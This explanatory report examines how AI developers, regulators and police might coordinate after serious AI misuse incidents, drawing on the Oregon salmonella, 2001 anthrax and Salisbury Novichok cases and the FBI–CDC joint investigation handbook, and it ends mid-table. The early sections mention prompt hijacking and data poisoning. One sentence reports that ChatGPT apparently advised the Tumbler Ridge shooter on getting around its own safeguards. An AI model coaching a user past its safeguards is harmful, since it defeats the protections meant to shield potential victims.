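# How AI developers, regulators and police coordinate during a serious misuse incident

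## What a serious AI misuse incident is and who responds to it

A serious AI misuse incident occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause, or nearly cause, death, mass harm or major disruption. After the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI held the shooter's ChatGPT conversations, the police handled the criminal case, and the province's privacy commissioner ran a separate inquiry and ordered OpenAI to produce documents for it, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

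Most such incidents will involve a similar division of roles. The developer, the company that builds and runs the model, can read the user's messages and the model's replies. Police can search a home and arrest someone. Regulators and government testing bodies want to know whether the same thing could happen again with another user or another company's model. Each needs something that another has, but laws on privacy, criminal procedure and corporate liability limit what they may share.

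Procedures for coordinating the response to a serious AI misuse incident are new. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still listed clarifying coordination and responsibilities as future work in its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). That item covered only developers, deployers and users of AI, not the police.

### What counts as misuse

NIST held the workshop behind that bulletin on 14 May 2026, with more than 400 participants. The White House's AI Action Plan had told the agency to help bring AI into existing incident response practices, and the first task was to define an AI incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories.

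One category is attacks on AI systems, in which someone without authority compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or the information on it. Examples include stealing a model, poisoning its training data and feeding it text that hijacks its instructions. The other category is harm from the use or failure of an AI system whose security nobody has breached. Raunak and Cihon include both misuse and malfunction in this category. Their examples of misuse were a person using a model to help create a bioweapon, a state running many accounts at one provider to carry out hacking operations, and someone using a model's outputs to train an uncensored version of it. Their examples of malfunction included invented facts and chatbots that encourage a user's delusions.

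Misuse here means harm that a person meant to cause with an AI system, and the rest of this report covers only severe cases.

The boundary between misuse and malfunction is less clear than the one between attacks and harms. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats malicious use and malfunction as separate classes of risk, while NIST groups them together. Grouping them suits engineers, who have to find and close the same gap whatever the user intended. Separating them suits detectives, because the user's intention is central to a criminal investigation. A single event can also involve both. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a *Mother Jones* report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. If that is correct, the user committed a crime and the product also failed.

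Federal guidance has since become most developed on a related problem, "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices for these incidents. The definition excludes anything directed by the agent's operator or an adversary, so most misuse falls outside the guidance because someone is steering the model towards a crime. Developers could still use some of the practices in misuse cases, including keeping evidence, coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government.

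### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people in the field often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, meant for learning and prevention. For example, a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards warns its competitors, without a particular victim or culprit in mind. In March 2025, the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share such information. The agreement covers three subjects (flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm) and restricts what recipients may do with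 the information.

In incident reporting, when an event meets a set definition, the developer sends a formal notice to a designated authority within a fixed period. The notice goes only from company to government and gives the authority the information it needs for oversight. The law usually requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily. At the NIST workshop, the Frontier Model Forum said it had no involvement in mandatory reporting.

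Incident response means containing the harm and recovering from it. Responders work while they are still unsure what they are dealing with, and they share information in whichever direction the situation requires. The Forum expects the developer's own technical, legal and security teams to lead, joined by outside lawyers, forensic consultants and, in serious cases, government agencies.

There are practical reasons to separate warning other companies, reporting to regulators and responding to incidents. If warning a competitor about a flaw automatically triggers a duty to report it to a regulator, companies will warn each other less. And an agency can collect reports without having anyone able to act on them. The Forum makes both arguments. It also cautions against broad definitions of a reportable incident and against deadlines too short for proper analysis. A government reader has reason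 to discount that advice somewhat, because the Forum's members are companies that must comply and have an obvious interest in narrow duties and longer deadlines. The reasons for separating the three still hold.

The Forum's scheme has no category for referrals, in which a developer itself decides to tell the police about a user, such as one who seems to be planning an attack. A referral concerns a named person, which information sharing normally does not, and it may well come before any incident that a company would have to report. The Forum's description of response also fits some events much better than others. A company's teams can plausibly lead when criminals are running a hacking campaign through its accounts. After a shooting or the release of a pathogen, they can suspend the account and study the logs, but the urgent work is at the scene and in hospitals, where they have no role.

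### Who can compel, who can punish and who can only advise

Police and many regulators can compel cooperation, and courts and some regulators can punish wrongdoing. Safety institutes, the government technical bodies that test advanced AI, can usually only give advice and run tests with the developer's consent.

| Body | Aim in an incident | What it holds | Can it compel? | Can it punish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
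| Developer | Stop the abuse, repair the safeguards | Conversations, account records, internal safety flags | No | It can close an account |
| US safety institute (CAISSI) | Understand what the model can do | Results of tests that developers agreed to | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Understand how criminals use AI | Test results, anonymised usage data | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Enforce EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers' documentation and reports | Yes | Yes, through fines by the European Commission |
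| State and national regulators | Enforce the particular law each one oversees | Complaints, reports, documents they have demanded | Often | Some directly, others by going to court |
| Police | Stop the person, find accomplices, build a case | The scene, seized devices, witnesses | Yes, often with a court's approval | No, courts do so after a prosecution |

The developer often sees the danger first. Its safety staff look for abuse and its security staff protect its systems, and they can usually see the user's prompts, the model's answers, payment and connection records, and notes on why the account was flagged. They can ban a user within minutes, but the user can switch to a competitor's product the same day. Company staff cannot search a house or question a suspect, and the legal department also has to consider the company's own position.

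The American safety institute, part of NIST, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the Trump administration began renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", a campaign that Hendrix (2026) examines in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* describes its job as being industry's main contact in the US government for testing and joint research. That work depends on agreements, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for tests before and after a model's release. CAISSI may therefore know a good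 deal about how a model could have helped an attacker without knowing who asked for that help.

CAISSI's remit has little to do with criminal cases. In March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: the adoption of American AI at home, conditions for its adoption abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. The centre also does not look equipped for casework. An Associated Press story from November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described a tiny division with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing its research. The PBS News version, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer thinking of briefing CAISSI on a live case would have to consider who else might hear about it.

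Other recent federal arrangements also rely on consent. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but it was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump said the force would coordinate among consumers, AI companies, the government and religious groups, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to lead US AI developments*.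 That task is very broad and does not sound investigative.

Britain's institute works more directly on crime. When the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it added a criminal misuse team that works with the Home office, the ministry responsible for policing. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave the team a research job, with AI-made child sexual abuse images as an early subject. The UK AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* describes modelling how AI could help at each stage of a crime, testing models for that help, having experts act as criminals, and analysing usage data for patterns of abuse. The usage data is anonymised and open-source, so it would be of little use for finding a particular person, though it can show that people are trying a certain trick. In an incident,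 the institute could tell detectives whether a model's answer was really dangerous, which few police forces could judge alone.

Unlike the other specialist bodies, the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers over developers. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission, acting through the Office, to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to the company, while the police of a member state are responsible for investigating the person who misused the model.

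Elsewhere the regulator is often a general one applying an older law. Canada's federal privacy commissioner opened an investigation in January 2026 into sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, and by June had found breaches of privacy law (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). Five months is quick for a regulator but too slow to stop an attack. The commissioner can demand evidence but cannot itself impose a fine. State attorneys general in the US work through the courts, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI lets the state's attorney general seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

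Even a legally binding order can take time to produce results. OpenAI responded to the British Columbia order by asking the province's Supreme Court to review it. Global News reported that the company has also lost a bid to keep the shooter's logs secret.

Police have the strongest powers over the suspect. Local officers usually reach the scene first, and a national force such as the FBI brings specialists and can work across borders. With a court's approval, police can seize a phone or require a company to hand over records. Police are weaker on the technical side. The title of Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* states the conclusion that researchers including Ardi Janjeva of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached after four months of consulting people in government, industry and law enforcement.

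### What deliberate outbreaks can and cannot teach

Police have shared cases with technical agencies before. When someone poisons food or releases a pathogen, health officers and detectives investigate the same event and question the same patients. Health officers are looking for the source so that nobody else falls ill, and will act on a strong probability, while detectives are trying to identify the culprit and need proof that will stand up in court. They also differ over what to keep secret. Patients speak frankly to health officers because they expect confidentiality, and the health department may want to warn the public the same day, but police would rather hold back details that only the culprit knows.

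Responders to a serious AI misuse incident face a similar conflict. The developer's safety staff want to learn which safeguard failed and whether other users have found the same way around it, while detectives want to prove what one user did and intended. A public warning might help other developers fix the weakness, but it could also reveal the weakness to copycats and show the suspect what the police have found. Health and police agencies have learned to work on the same event without spoiling each other's work, so their approach is worth studying closely.

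Unlike the health department, a public body that had no part in the poisoning, the developer is a private company whose product was involved. Its position is closer to that of the restaurant that served the poisoned food. Victims may sue it, a regulator may fine it, and in some circumstances prosecutors may charge it. Anything it tells a joint team could become evidence against it, so its lawyers have good reason to slow the exchange of information when speed matters. Police, meanwhile, worry that a possible defendant is helping to run the inquiry.

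In an AI misuse incident, the record of what a user asked a model, and why the company's systems did or did not react, may exist only on the company's servers, where its own staff search it and decide what is relevant. Police can recover some conversations from a suspect's phone, but the phone will not contain the company's internal safety flags. In a disease outbreak, by contrast, the evidence is scattered among patients, kitchens, hospitals and laboratories, and investigators can often check one source against another.

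No organization has quite the role in AI misuse incidents that a health department has in disease outbreaks. Health departments can usually require doctors to report certain diseases, and many can close a kitchen. The American and British safety institutes have technical knowledge but no such powers. The EU's AI Office has powers over companies in one jurisdiction, but many of the leading developers are in another.

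Sometimes the developer has no records to give the police. The UK institute points out that some companies release models small enough to run on a phone, and anyone who downloads one can use it without sending anything to the company that made it. The only record of the misuse is then on the suspect's device, and the case looks much more like ordinary police work.

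## How police and health agencies have handled deliberate poisonings and outbreaks

The fullest records of police and health officers working on the same attack come from three cases: salmonella in an Oregon town in 1984, anthrax in the US mail in 2001, and a nerve agent in Salisbury and Amesbury, England, in 2018. In Oregon, police found the cause a year after the outbreak. In the anthrax case, the FBI and the health agencies ran separate, parallel inquiries. In Salisbury, counterterrorism police led the investigation.

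### Oregon, 1984

Between 9 September and 10 October 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, a small town on the Columbia River, fell ill with salmonella poisoning. Forty-five were hospitalised and nobody died. These figures come from the full account, *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination of Restaurant Salad Bars*, which Thomas Török and colleagues published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 1997.

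State and county health officers, with help from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, interviewed customers and staff and traced most of the cases to ten restaurants. Eight of the ten had salad bars, compared with three of the town's 28 other restaurants. But the contaminated items differed from one restaurant to the next, and investigators could not find a supplier, food or water source that all ten shared.

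The remaining possible source was the restaurant staff. Many workers had fallen ill, some before their customers, and infected food handlers are a well-known cause of salmonella outbreaks. State officials concluded that workers had probably contaminated the food through poor hygiene, but this did not explain how employees of ten separate restaurants had all picked up the same strain within a few weeks. Török and colleagues found no evidence that sick employees had started the outbreak, though some may have helped to spread it.

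The investigators considered sabotage but had reasonable grounds for setting it aside. Nobody had claimed responsibility, there was no apparent motive, and somebody would have had to contaminate the salad bars repeatedly over several weeks without being seen. The investigators also knew of no earlier attack like it, and many ordinary outbreaks are never traced to a source.

Some residents suspected the followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, an Indian guru whose commune was fighting county officials over land use. Jim Weaver, an Oregon congressman, accused them on the House floor in February 1985. He was right, but he had no proof, and the health finding suggested otherwise.

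Investigators found proof after the commune's leadership split. In September 1985 Rajneesh's secretary, Ma Anand Sheela, left for Europe, and he publicly accused her and her associates of the poisoning and other crimes. A joint federal and state task force searched the commune and found a salmonella culture in its medical laboratory that scientists could not distinguish from the outbreak strain. Former members described pouring cultures over salad bars as a trial run for keeping other voters at home during the November 1984 county election. Sheela and the nurse who ran the laboratory later pleaded guilty. Scientists could compare the strains only because laboratories still had bacteria from the patients a year later, long after the health investigation had ended.

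Török and colleagues' paper appeared almost twelve years after that search. Health officials had feared that a detailed account would inspire imitators, since the attack had needed little skill or money. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any copying. Newspapers covered the prosecutions, but doctors and health departments lacked a careful explanation of how competent investigators had considered sabotage and wrongly rejected it. By 1997 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had released sarin in the Tokyo subway, and withholding the Oregon account could no longer keep the idea of such attacks from spreading.

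### The anthrax letters, 2001

In October 2001 doctors in Florida diagnosed the first US case of inhalational anthrax in more than twenty years, in an employee of American Media, a tabloid publisher. By the end of November, 22 people had caught anthrax from spores sent through the post, and five had died. Investigators recovered four letters. The best official account of the medical response is *Bioterrorism* (2003) by the GAO, Congress's audit office, which interviewed officials in all six places where people had come into contact with spores.

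| Place | Skin anthrax | Inhalational anthrax | Letter recovered there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 0 | 2 | No |
| New York | 7 | 1 | Yes |
| New Jersey | 4 | 2 | No |
| Capitol Hill | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Washington region | 0 | 5 | No |
| Connecticut | 0 | 1 | No |

According to GAO, nobody fell ill on Capitol Hill, where someone opened an anthrax letter and the danger was obvious at once, but there were five cases of inhalational anthrax, the deadlier form, in the Washington region, where the same mail had passed through sealed. Until then, CDC had assumed that sealed letters carried little risk of inhalational anthrax, and it recommended preventive antibiotics only for people exposed to an opened one. After a Washington postal worker who had presumably handled only sealed letters developed the disease, CDC extended its advice to anyone who had been in contact with either kind.

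*The Anthrax Fumble*, an article in The Nation that relies heavily on CDC officials, alleges that the FBI's handling of the letters kept CDC from seeing its mistake sooner. By its account, the FBI never let CDC examine any of the letters. Mitchell Cohen, the CDC scientist who dealt with the FBI on anthrax, had seen only photographs of the one sent to the television presenter Tom Brokaw, which the FBI received on 12 October. CDC judged from conference calls and press reports that this letter endangered only those who opened it. GAO did not examine the allegation because it left the criminal investigation out of its review.

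An anthrax letter to Senator Tom Daschle followed on 15 October. The FBI sent it to an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, where scientists counted more than a billion spores. They told CDC the next day that the powder went "poof", meaning it easily became airborne. The FBI had also told them that the envelope was well sealed, and they predicted limited spread. CDC passed that reassurance on to the Postal Service. The Brentwood sorting centre in Washington, which had handled the letter, stayed open until 21 October, and two of its workers, Thomas Morris Jr. and Joseph Curseen Jr., died. The FBI did not test whether spores could escape from a closed envelope until the last week of October. It found that they could escape through tiny holes in the paper when a sorting machine squeezed the envelope.

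The Nation argued that four of the five deaths were possibly preventable. The FBI did not answer the magazine's questions. Jeffrey Koplan, CDC's director at the time, confirmed part of the story in a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, saying that no CDC staff had gone to the Army laboratory to watch the tests. His letter is good support for the claim that CDC worked from second-hand information.

The claim that access would have saved lives is much weaker, mainly because, by the magazine's own account, the Army scientists had the powder and still expected it to stay put. CDC's specialists might have asked a different question, because their job was to think about mail sorters as well as weapons, but nobody knows whether they would have done so within the few days that mattered. Cohen thought all three agencies were at fault.

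If a government safety institute heard by phone about a user's conversations with a chatbot, it would be in much the same position as CDC. It could give an opinion, but only on the facts someone else chose to mention.

The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that the person who sent the 2001 anthrax letters had worked at the Army institute at Fort Detrick that was testing them, though the scientific part of the case is still disputed. If the conclusion is correct, investigators relied for technical help on an organisation that was also a possible source of the weapon and so may not have been neutral. Police may likewise have to rely on an AI developer whose own product is in question.

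Local and state health officials, who supplied most of GAO's evidence on coordination, said the criminal investigation had sometimes kept them from getting information. In one of the six places, health officials could not get details from the FBI because they lacked security clearances, and they thought that knowing more about the spores earlier might have changed their response. A laboratory director said the investigation had restricted what he could tell doctors about test results. Others worried that they were withholding facts the public needed to judge its own risk. GAO did not check these accounts against the FBI's, but officials in different places described similar obstacles.

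On the whole, police and health departments coordinated better than popular accounts suggest. Under most local plans, they were already supposed to work together, and they had gained practice from years of hoax letters. Officials generally described communication among local agencies as effective. Coordination was worst with organizations that the plans had left out. Environmental and military teams sometimes met health officials for the first time during the response, then disagreed with them over testing procedures and protective clothing. One fire department waited weeks for the health department's advice on what its crews should wear.

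Health officials also had no established way of talking to postal managers and unions, and they struggled to agree on how and when to give workers preventive drugs. According to The Nation, the Postal Service learned from the media that anthrax was arriving by mail in New York and Washington. GAO found that coordination was easier where agencies had signed agreements in advance, and that it otherwise often depended on whether officials happened to know each other.

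CDC ran the federal health response from an improvised centre in an auditorium. It had no ready list of outside anthrax experts and no group responsible for analysing all the incoming information. Its alert network reached every state health department but connected to all local departments in only 13 states, and many private doctors had no email.

CDC reasonably changed its advice as scientists learned more, but its officials admitted that they had not explained how uncertain they were. Some places received ciprofloxacin, which the press had praised, and others received doxycycline after CDC had judged it equally effective. People given doxycycline wondered whether they were getting worse treatment. In December, as many patients finished a 60-day course, CDC announced that they might want to consider another 40 days.

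GAO's *Anthrax Detection* (2005) examined how federal agencies had tested 286 postal facilities for anthrax spores. Twenty-three tested positive, including one in Wallingford, Connecticut, where spores were found only in the fourth round of testing. Nobody had validated the methods, so a negative result could not show that a building was clean. The same caution applies when an AI company searches its logs and reports no sign of other abusers, unless it can say what the search would have missed.

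During the outbreak, the CDC placed a liaison officer with the FBI, and afterwards it made the post permanent. The two agencies then trained together and later produced a handbook for joint investigations.

### Salisbury and Amesbury, 2018

On 4 March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia collapsed in the centre of Salisbury. Russian agents had put Novichok, a military nerve agent, on his front door handle. Both Skripals survived, as did a detective who was poisoned at the house. On 30 June, seven miles away in Amesbury, Charlie Rowley gave his partner Dawn Sturgess what looked like a bottle of perfume but contained Novichok from the same attack. She died on 8 July, and he survived with lasting damage to his health.

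Lord Hughes of Ombersley, a retired judge, led a public inquiry that examined how the agencies had acted. His report, *The Dawn Sturgess Inquiry* (Hughes, 2025), draws on 40 witnesses in open hearings and on secret evidence that he could not publish. He said his public findings are consistent with the secret evidence, but outsiders cannot check this.

Information about Skripal's background did not reach the officers on the first night, although this did little harm. They identified him from the driving licence in his wallet and found nothing about him on the Wiltshire Police systems. The duty officer at the regional counterterrorism unit told them he had no record either and that they should treat the incident as routine. He had found a note of a 2011 airport interview in which Skripal's son described his father as a retired Russian intelligence officer. He mentioned the interview to them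 but not this description.

Detectives learned who Skripal was from the internet. A doctor at the hospital separately found out the same way, and the detective who spoke to him that night was relieved not to have to decide whether he could share what he knew. Hughes found that the police's lack of prior knowledge made little or no difference to the investigation, but that Wiltshire Police should have had some warning that sensitive information existed.

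#### The warning that nobody gave

Most of the argument since has been about what officials told the public. Public Health England, then the national health protection agency, was mainly responsible for this, working with a government panel of scientists and the Chief Medical Officer, Sally Davies. On 11 March they advised people who had been in the affected pub and restaurant to wash their clothes and wipe their belongings. They also said that fewer than 500 people were involved. This was meant to reassure, but some listeners took it to mean that hundreds were in danger.

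The advice not to pick up anything you had not dropped yourself came only in July, after Sturgess had been poisoned. Officials had considered it in March. Notes of a Public Health England meeting on 9 March record a move towards telling the public not to touch unidentified containers. A health department paper of 15 March listed someone accidentally finding discarded poison as one of three scenarios, although the Public Health England official who was supposed to be involved told the inquiry that she never saw it. In an interview in June, before the second poisoning, a department official said they had thought of a discarded bottle but decided "not to stoke panic" over a hypothetical. They had also assumed that the assassin would behave professionally.

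Hughes concluded that officials probably deliberately chose not to give the warning, and that this was reasonable. Trained agents seemed unlikely to leave a lethal weapon where a stranger could find it. If they had, it could have been anywhere along their route, including London, and a warning would have frightened a great many people. He also doubted that a warning would have saved Sturgess, because Rowley had probably found the bottle before officials could have issued one.

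He did criticise them for failing to record the decision. Davies came to believe, wrongly, that she had given the warning in March. She said so in public, the Home Secretary repeated it to Parliament, and Public Health England told the World Health Organization the same thing. Six years later, witnesses had no minute to consult and were trying to reconstruct a decision that some of them could barely remember.

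#### What the police kept back

Counterterrorism police did not tell Public Health England which routes the suspects had taken to, from and around Salisbury, or that the suspects had contaminated a hotel room in east London. Public Health England's senior medical adviser said the police had not asked for his advice on the covert investigation before the Amesbury poisoning. The police commander in charge accepted the main facts when giving evidence.

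Hughes nevertheless found the secrecy entirely reasonable. A hostile state would have wanted to know what detectives had discovered, and information is very hard to control once it spreads. He also thought the health agency could have done little with the information. There were gaps in the camera footage of the suspects, so their routes could not show where any leftover poison might be. When the government's scientists saw the material in July, they did not think it made the existing advice wrong. At most, Hughes said, it might have given officials another reason to issue the warning about picking things up.

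His reasoning is stronger on the routes than on the hotel room, because dealing with a contaminated room used by the public is close to a health agency's ordinary work. There is also the question of who should judge whether the information would make a difference. In the spring, the police made that judgement for the scientists, who later saw the information and decided that it would have changed little.

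#### At the scene in Amesbury

The clearest failure was that agencies did not widely share the fact, which was not secret, that nerve agent poisoning can look like an opiate overdose. Both can cause pinpoint pupils, slow breathing and coma, and the first people to reach the Skripals suspected drugs. After that, every officer and paramedic in the area had reason to know about the resemblance. The national centre for chemical and biological incidents issued a note on nerve agent symptoms in March, but sent it only to specialist advisers and commanders. Nobody circulated it more widely after the attack became public, and neither that note nor a more general one mentioned the confusion with overdoses. Hughes found that police officers could and should have had such advice.

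When Rowley fell ill a few hours after Sturgess, the paramedics suspected a nerve agent. The police thought it was a drugs case, gave that view priority, and held to it even after the paramedics explained their suspicion. Hughes called this an error of coordination. He did not think ignorance of the symptoms was the main cause, though better information might have made the officers more open-minded.

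The next day a detective sergeant told the coroner by email that the ambulance and fire crews had "panicked somewhat" and that the couple were "two well-known drug addicts", the Sidmouth Herald reported from the hearings. Sturgess was not a known drug user. The officer apologised at the inquiry and accepted that "there was no intelligence" behind the remark, according to BBC News' *Officer apologises for comment about Novichok victim*.

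These mistakes did not change what happened to the two patients. Bevan Brittan (2025), the law firm that represented the ambulance service, summarises the finding that Sturgess's condition was unsurvivable before the crew arrived, and that police and hospital errors did not injure either patient further. The firm had an interest in the outcome, but its summary matches Hughes's own text.

In a statement published by their solicitors, Birnberg Peirce, Sturgess's family read the inquiry as finding the public health response deficient. Their reading fits Hughes's criticism of the training given to emergency crews, but he declined to fault the decision on public warnings. The family also objected that the inquiry made no recommendations (Coutts and Maskery, 2025, *Dawn Sturgess's family respond to findings of final report into her death*). Wiltshire Police have made changes anyway, and now use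 body-worn cameras to record the quick discussions in which emergency services make urgent decisions at a scene, according to Hello Rayo's *Wiltshire Police issue apology to Dawn Sturgess's family following final inquiry report*.

### Failures that recur

Responders first blamed the attack in The Dalles on poor kitchen hygiene and the one in Amesbury on drugs. Both were sensible guesses, because most salmonella outbreaks are accidents and most people found unconscious with pinpoint pupils have taken opiates. Company staff who take a violent conversation for fiction will usually be right as well. Responders went wrong by keeping these explanations after investigators in The Dalles could not find a common source and trained paramedics in Amesbury said they suspected a nerve agent.

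In both cases, the agency that held the evidence decided alone what its partners needed to know. Hughes documented this in Salisbury and thought it justified. In the anthrax case, the evidence that the FBI kept CDC away from the letters comes from CDC officials, and GAO recorded similar complaints from local health departments. Neither official review found that fuller sharing would have saved a life.

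Warnings were slowest to reach people who were close to the danger but not involved in running the response. Postal workers sorted contaminated mail while experts debated the risk to those who opened it. Specialists in Wiltshire received a note on symptoms, but ordinary patrol officers did not. In an AI case, the people warned late might be a rival company's safety staff or people at a school the user has named.

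Officials in Oregon and Salisbury withheld information to avoid panic or imitation. They had reasonable grounds for caution, but they managed the secrecy poorly. The Oregon paper stayed unpublished for more than a decade after the culprits had pleaded guilty, and the Salisbury officials left no record of their decision, which made it hard to check later whether the reasons still held.

Reviewers have also seen much less of the police side than of the health side. GAO left the criminal investigation out of its 2003 review and did not examine the FBI's sampling in 2005, because the case was still open. Part of Hughes's report is secret. The health agencies' mistakes are therefore documented in detail, while the argument for police secrecy rests largely on the police's own statements and on evidence that only a judge has seen.

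## The joint investigation model built by the FBI and CDC

After the anthrax letters, the FBI and CDC wrote a procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks together. According to CDC, the two agencies had found that they sometimes needed similar information and that their interviewing styles suited different situations. An early version was the FBI's *Criminal and Epidemiological Investigation Handbook* (2011). The FBI and CDC's *Joint Criminal and Epidemiological Investigations Handbook* (2015) is fuller. The 2015 handbook is guidance that local agencies can adapt to their own laws and staffing.

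The procedure starts when a health department or a police force notices something that both consider suspicious and calls the other. They hold a conference call to share what they know and judge whether somebody may have caused the illness on purpose, which determines whether they investigate together. A joint investigation should establish what the pathogen is, how it spread, where and when people were exposed, who else may have been, and who released it.

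The handbook describes six elements: relationships, information sharing, joint threat assessment, joint investigation, written agreements and training. Agencies need the relationships, agreements and training in place before an incident.

### Contacts and agreements made in advance

The FBI and CDC start with personal contacts because officials who know each other share more information. Each of the FBI's 56 field offices has a weapons of mass destruction (WMD) coordinator, a special agent who is the local specialist on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and a health department's usual contact. Coordinators visit universities and companies, train emergency crews and investigate WMD crimes. In an emergency, the coordinator asks headquarters to evaluate the threat and send help, and can quickly find out whether a patient has a criminal record or links to a known threat.

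The network has not always been as strong as that description suggests. *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Weapons of Mass Destruction Coordinator Program* (2009), a report by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, found that the FBI had no written qualifications for coordinators. Its auditors interviewed more than 80 FBI officials and employees and worked in eight field divisions. When an internal review asked coordinators for the main WMD threats in their area, many could not name them, and some borrowed answers from colleagues elsewhere. Only 21 of the 56 field divisions had assigned a particular intelligence analyst to work with the coordinator.

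By 2015 the FBI had introduced written qualifications and a certification programme, according to the handbook. The system still depends on experienced people staying in their posts. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that firings had left big gaps in expertise across the Justice Department and the FBI, and that the field offices where the coordinators work had lost staff. The FBI replied that it remained ready to support state and local police.

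A memorandum of understanding (MOU), a written agreement between agencies on roles and procedures, gives some protection against the effects of staff turnover. The FBI and CDC advise agencies to include the facts that should prompt a call, the steps of the threat assessment, the rules for joint interviews, and the handling of samples and results. Each side's lawyers should work out in advance what privacy law permits and include it in the MOU. The FBI and CDC admit that MOUs are hard to write because so many bodies must agree to them. The CDC and the Justice Department convened a group that drafted a model text.

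Agencies should sign the agreement before they hold an exercise, so that they can use the exercise to test the procedure and then correct it. Training together also helps them learn each other's vocabulary. To a health officer, a "case" is a patient, "surveillance" is the collection of health data and a "suspect" is someone who may be infected. Detectives use all three words differently. "Agent" means a pathogen to public health staff and an officer to the FBI, and AI companies would use it to mean software that carries out tasks on its own.

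### Why the call comes before proof

Police and health officials generally wait to exchange information until they have confirmed a crime or an outbreak, which the FBI and CDC argue is too late. Many of the pathogens that an attacker might use also occur in nature, and their first symptoms often resemble flu. Doctors may hesitate to report an illness they cannot name, and a report can take days or weeks to reach the health department. Meanwhile the disease spreads and the attacker can strike again. If police and the health department both wait for proof, each may lack information that the other already has, such as who is ill or who has been making threats.

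The agencies therefore agree on triggers, facts that should make one contact the other. Triggers for health officials include:

- a positive laboratory test for a pathogen that could serve as a weapon
- plague in an area where it does not normally occur
- anthrax in the lungs instead of on the skin
- several adults with the same unexplained rash
- a common disease that is unusually deadly or does not respond to the usual treatment

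Triggers for police include:

- intelligence that someone unlawfully possesses a biological agent
- the seizure of equipment for producing or spreading one
- the discovery of literature on how to do so
- a hazardous materials call at which crews find a biological agent

The FBI and CDC offer both lists as a starting point and expect agencies to add or remove items. Some items are precise, but others are very loose. "Large numbers of patients with similar symptoms or disease" could describe an ordinary flu season. The two agencies accept false alarms in exchange for early warning, and they ask officials not to think badly of a colleague who raises one. They do not estimate how many false alarms a health department would raise. A county may have few enough odd outbreaks to tolerate loose triggers, but an AI developer with hundreds of millions of users would need much tighter ones.

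The handbook says health officials should call the FBI "immediately" but sets no deadline. Its appendices include a stricter rule from the 2013 list of nationally notifiable diseases, which required state health departments to telephone CDC within four hours about a case of anthrax with no recognised source.

The outbreak in The Dalles is a useful test of these triggers. Salmonella is a common infection, but the town had a large, unexplained increase in cases, which is enough for a call under the 2015 lists. Because investigators found no shared source, they would then have had grounds to treat the event as a possible attack. The FBI would have searched its files, and local police could have told health officials about the commune's dispute with the county. Nobody knows whether that would have exposed the plot. The test is also biased in the model's favor, because the two agencies wrote the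 lists long after the Oregon case and knew how it had ended.

### The three outcomes of the threat assessment

The joint threat assessment is a quick shared judgement on whether an event is deliberate. It can take place at the scene, but the FBI and CDC recommend a conference call. Participants should include the WMD coordinator, a local police officer with WMD training, the state's chief epidemiologist, a laboratory director, a communications officer and someone from the regional fusion centre, an office where police and intelligence agencies pool information.

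Health officials speak first. They explain why they are worried, describe the patients' jobs, travel and recent activities, and give the laboratory results and their theories about the source. The police then describe current threats in the area and any intelligence that might relate to the patients. If an essential fact is missing, the group can postpone its judgement. Otherwise it chooses one of three outcomes, which it can revise later.

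| Outcome | Typical grounds | What health officials do | What the FBI and police do |
|---|---|---|---|
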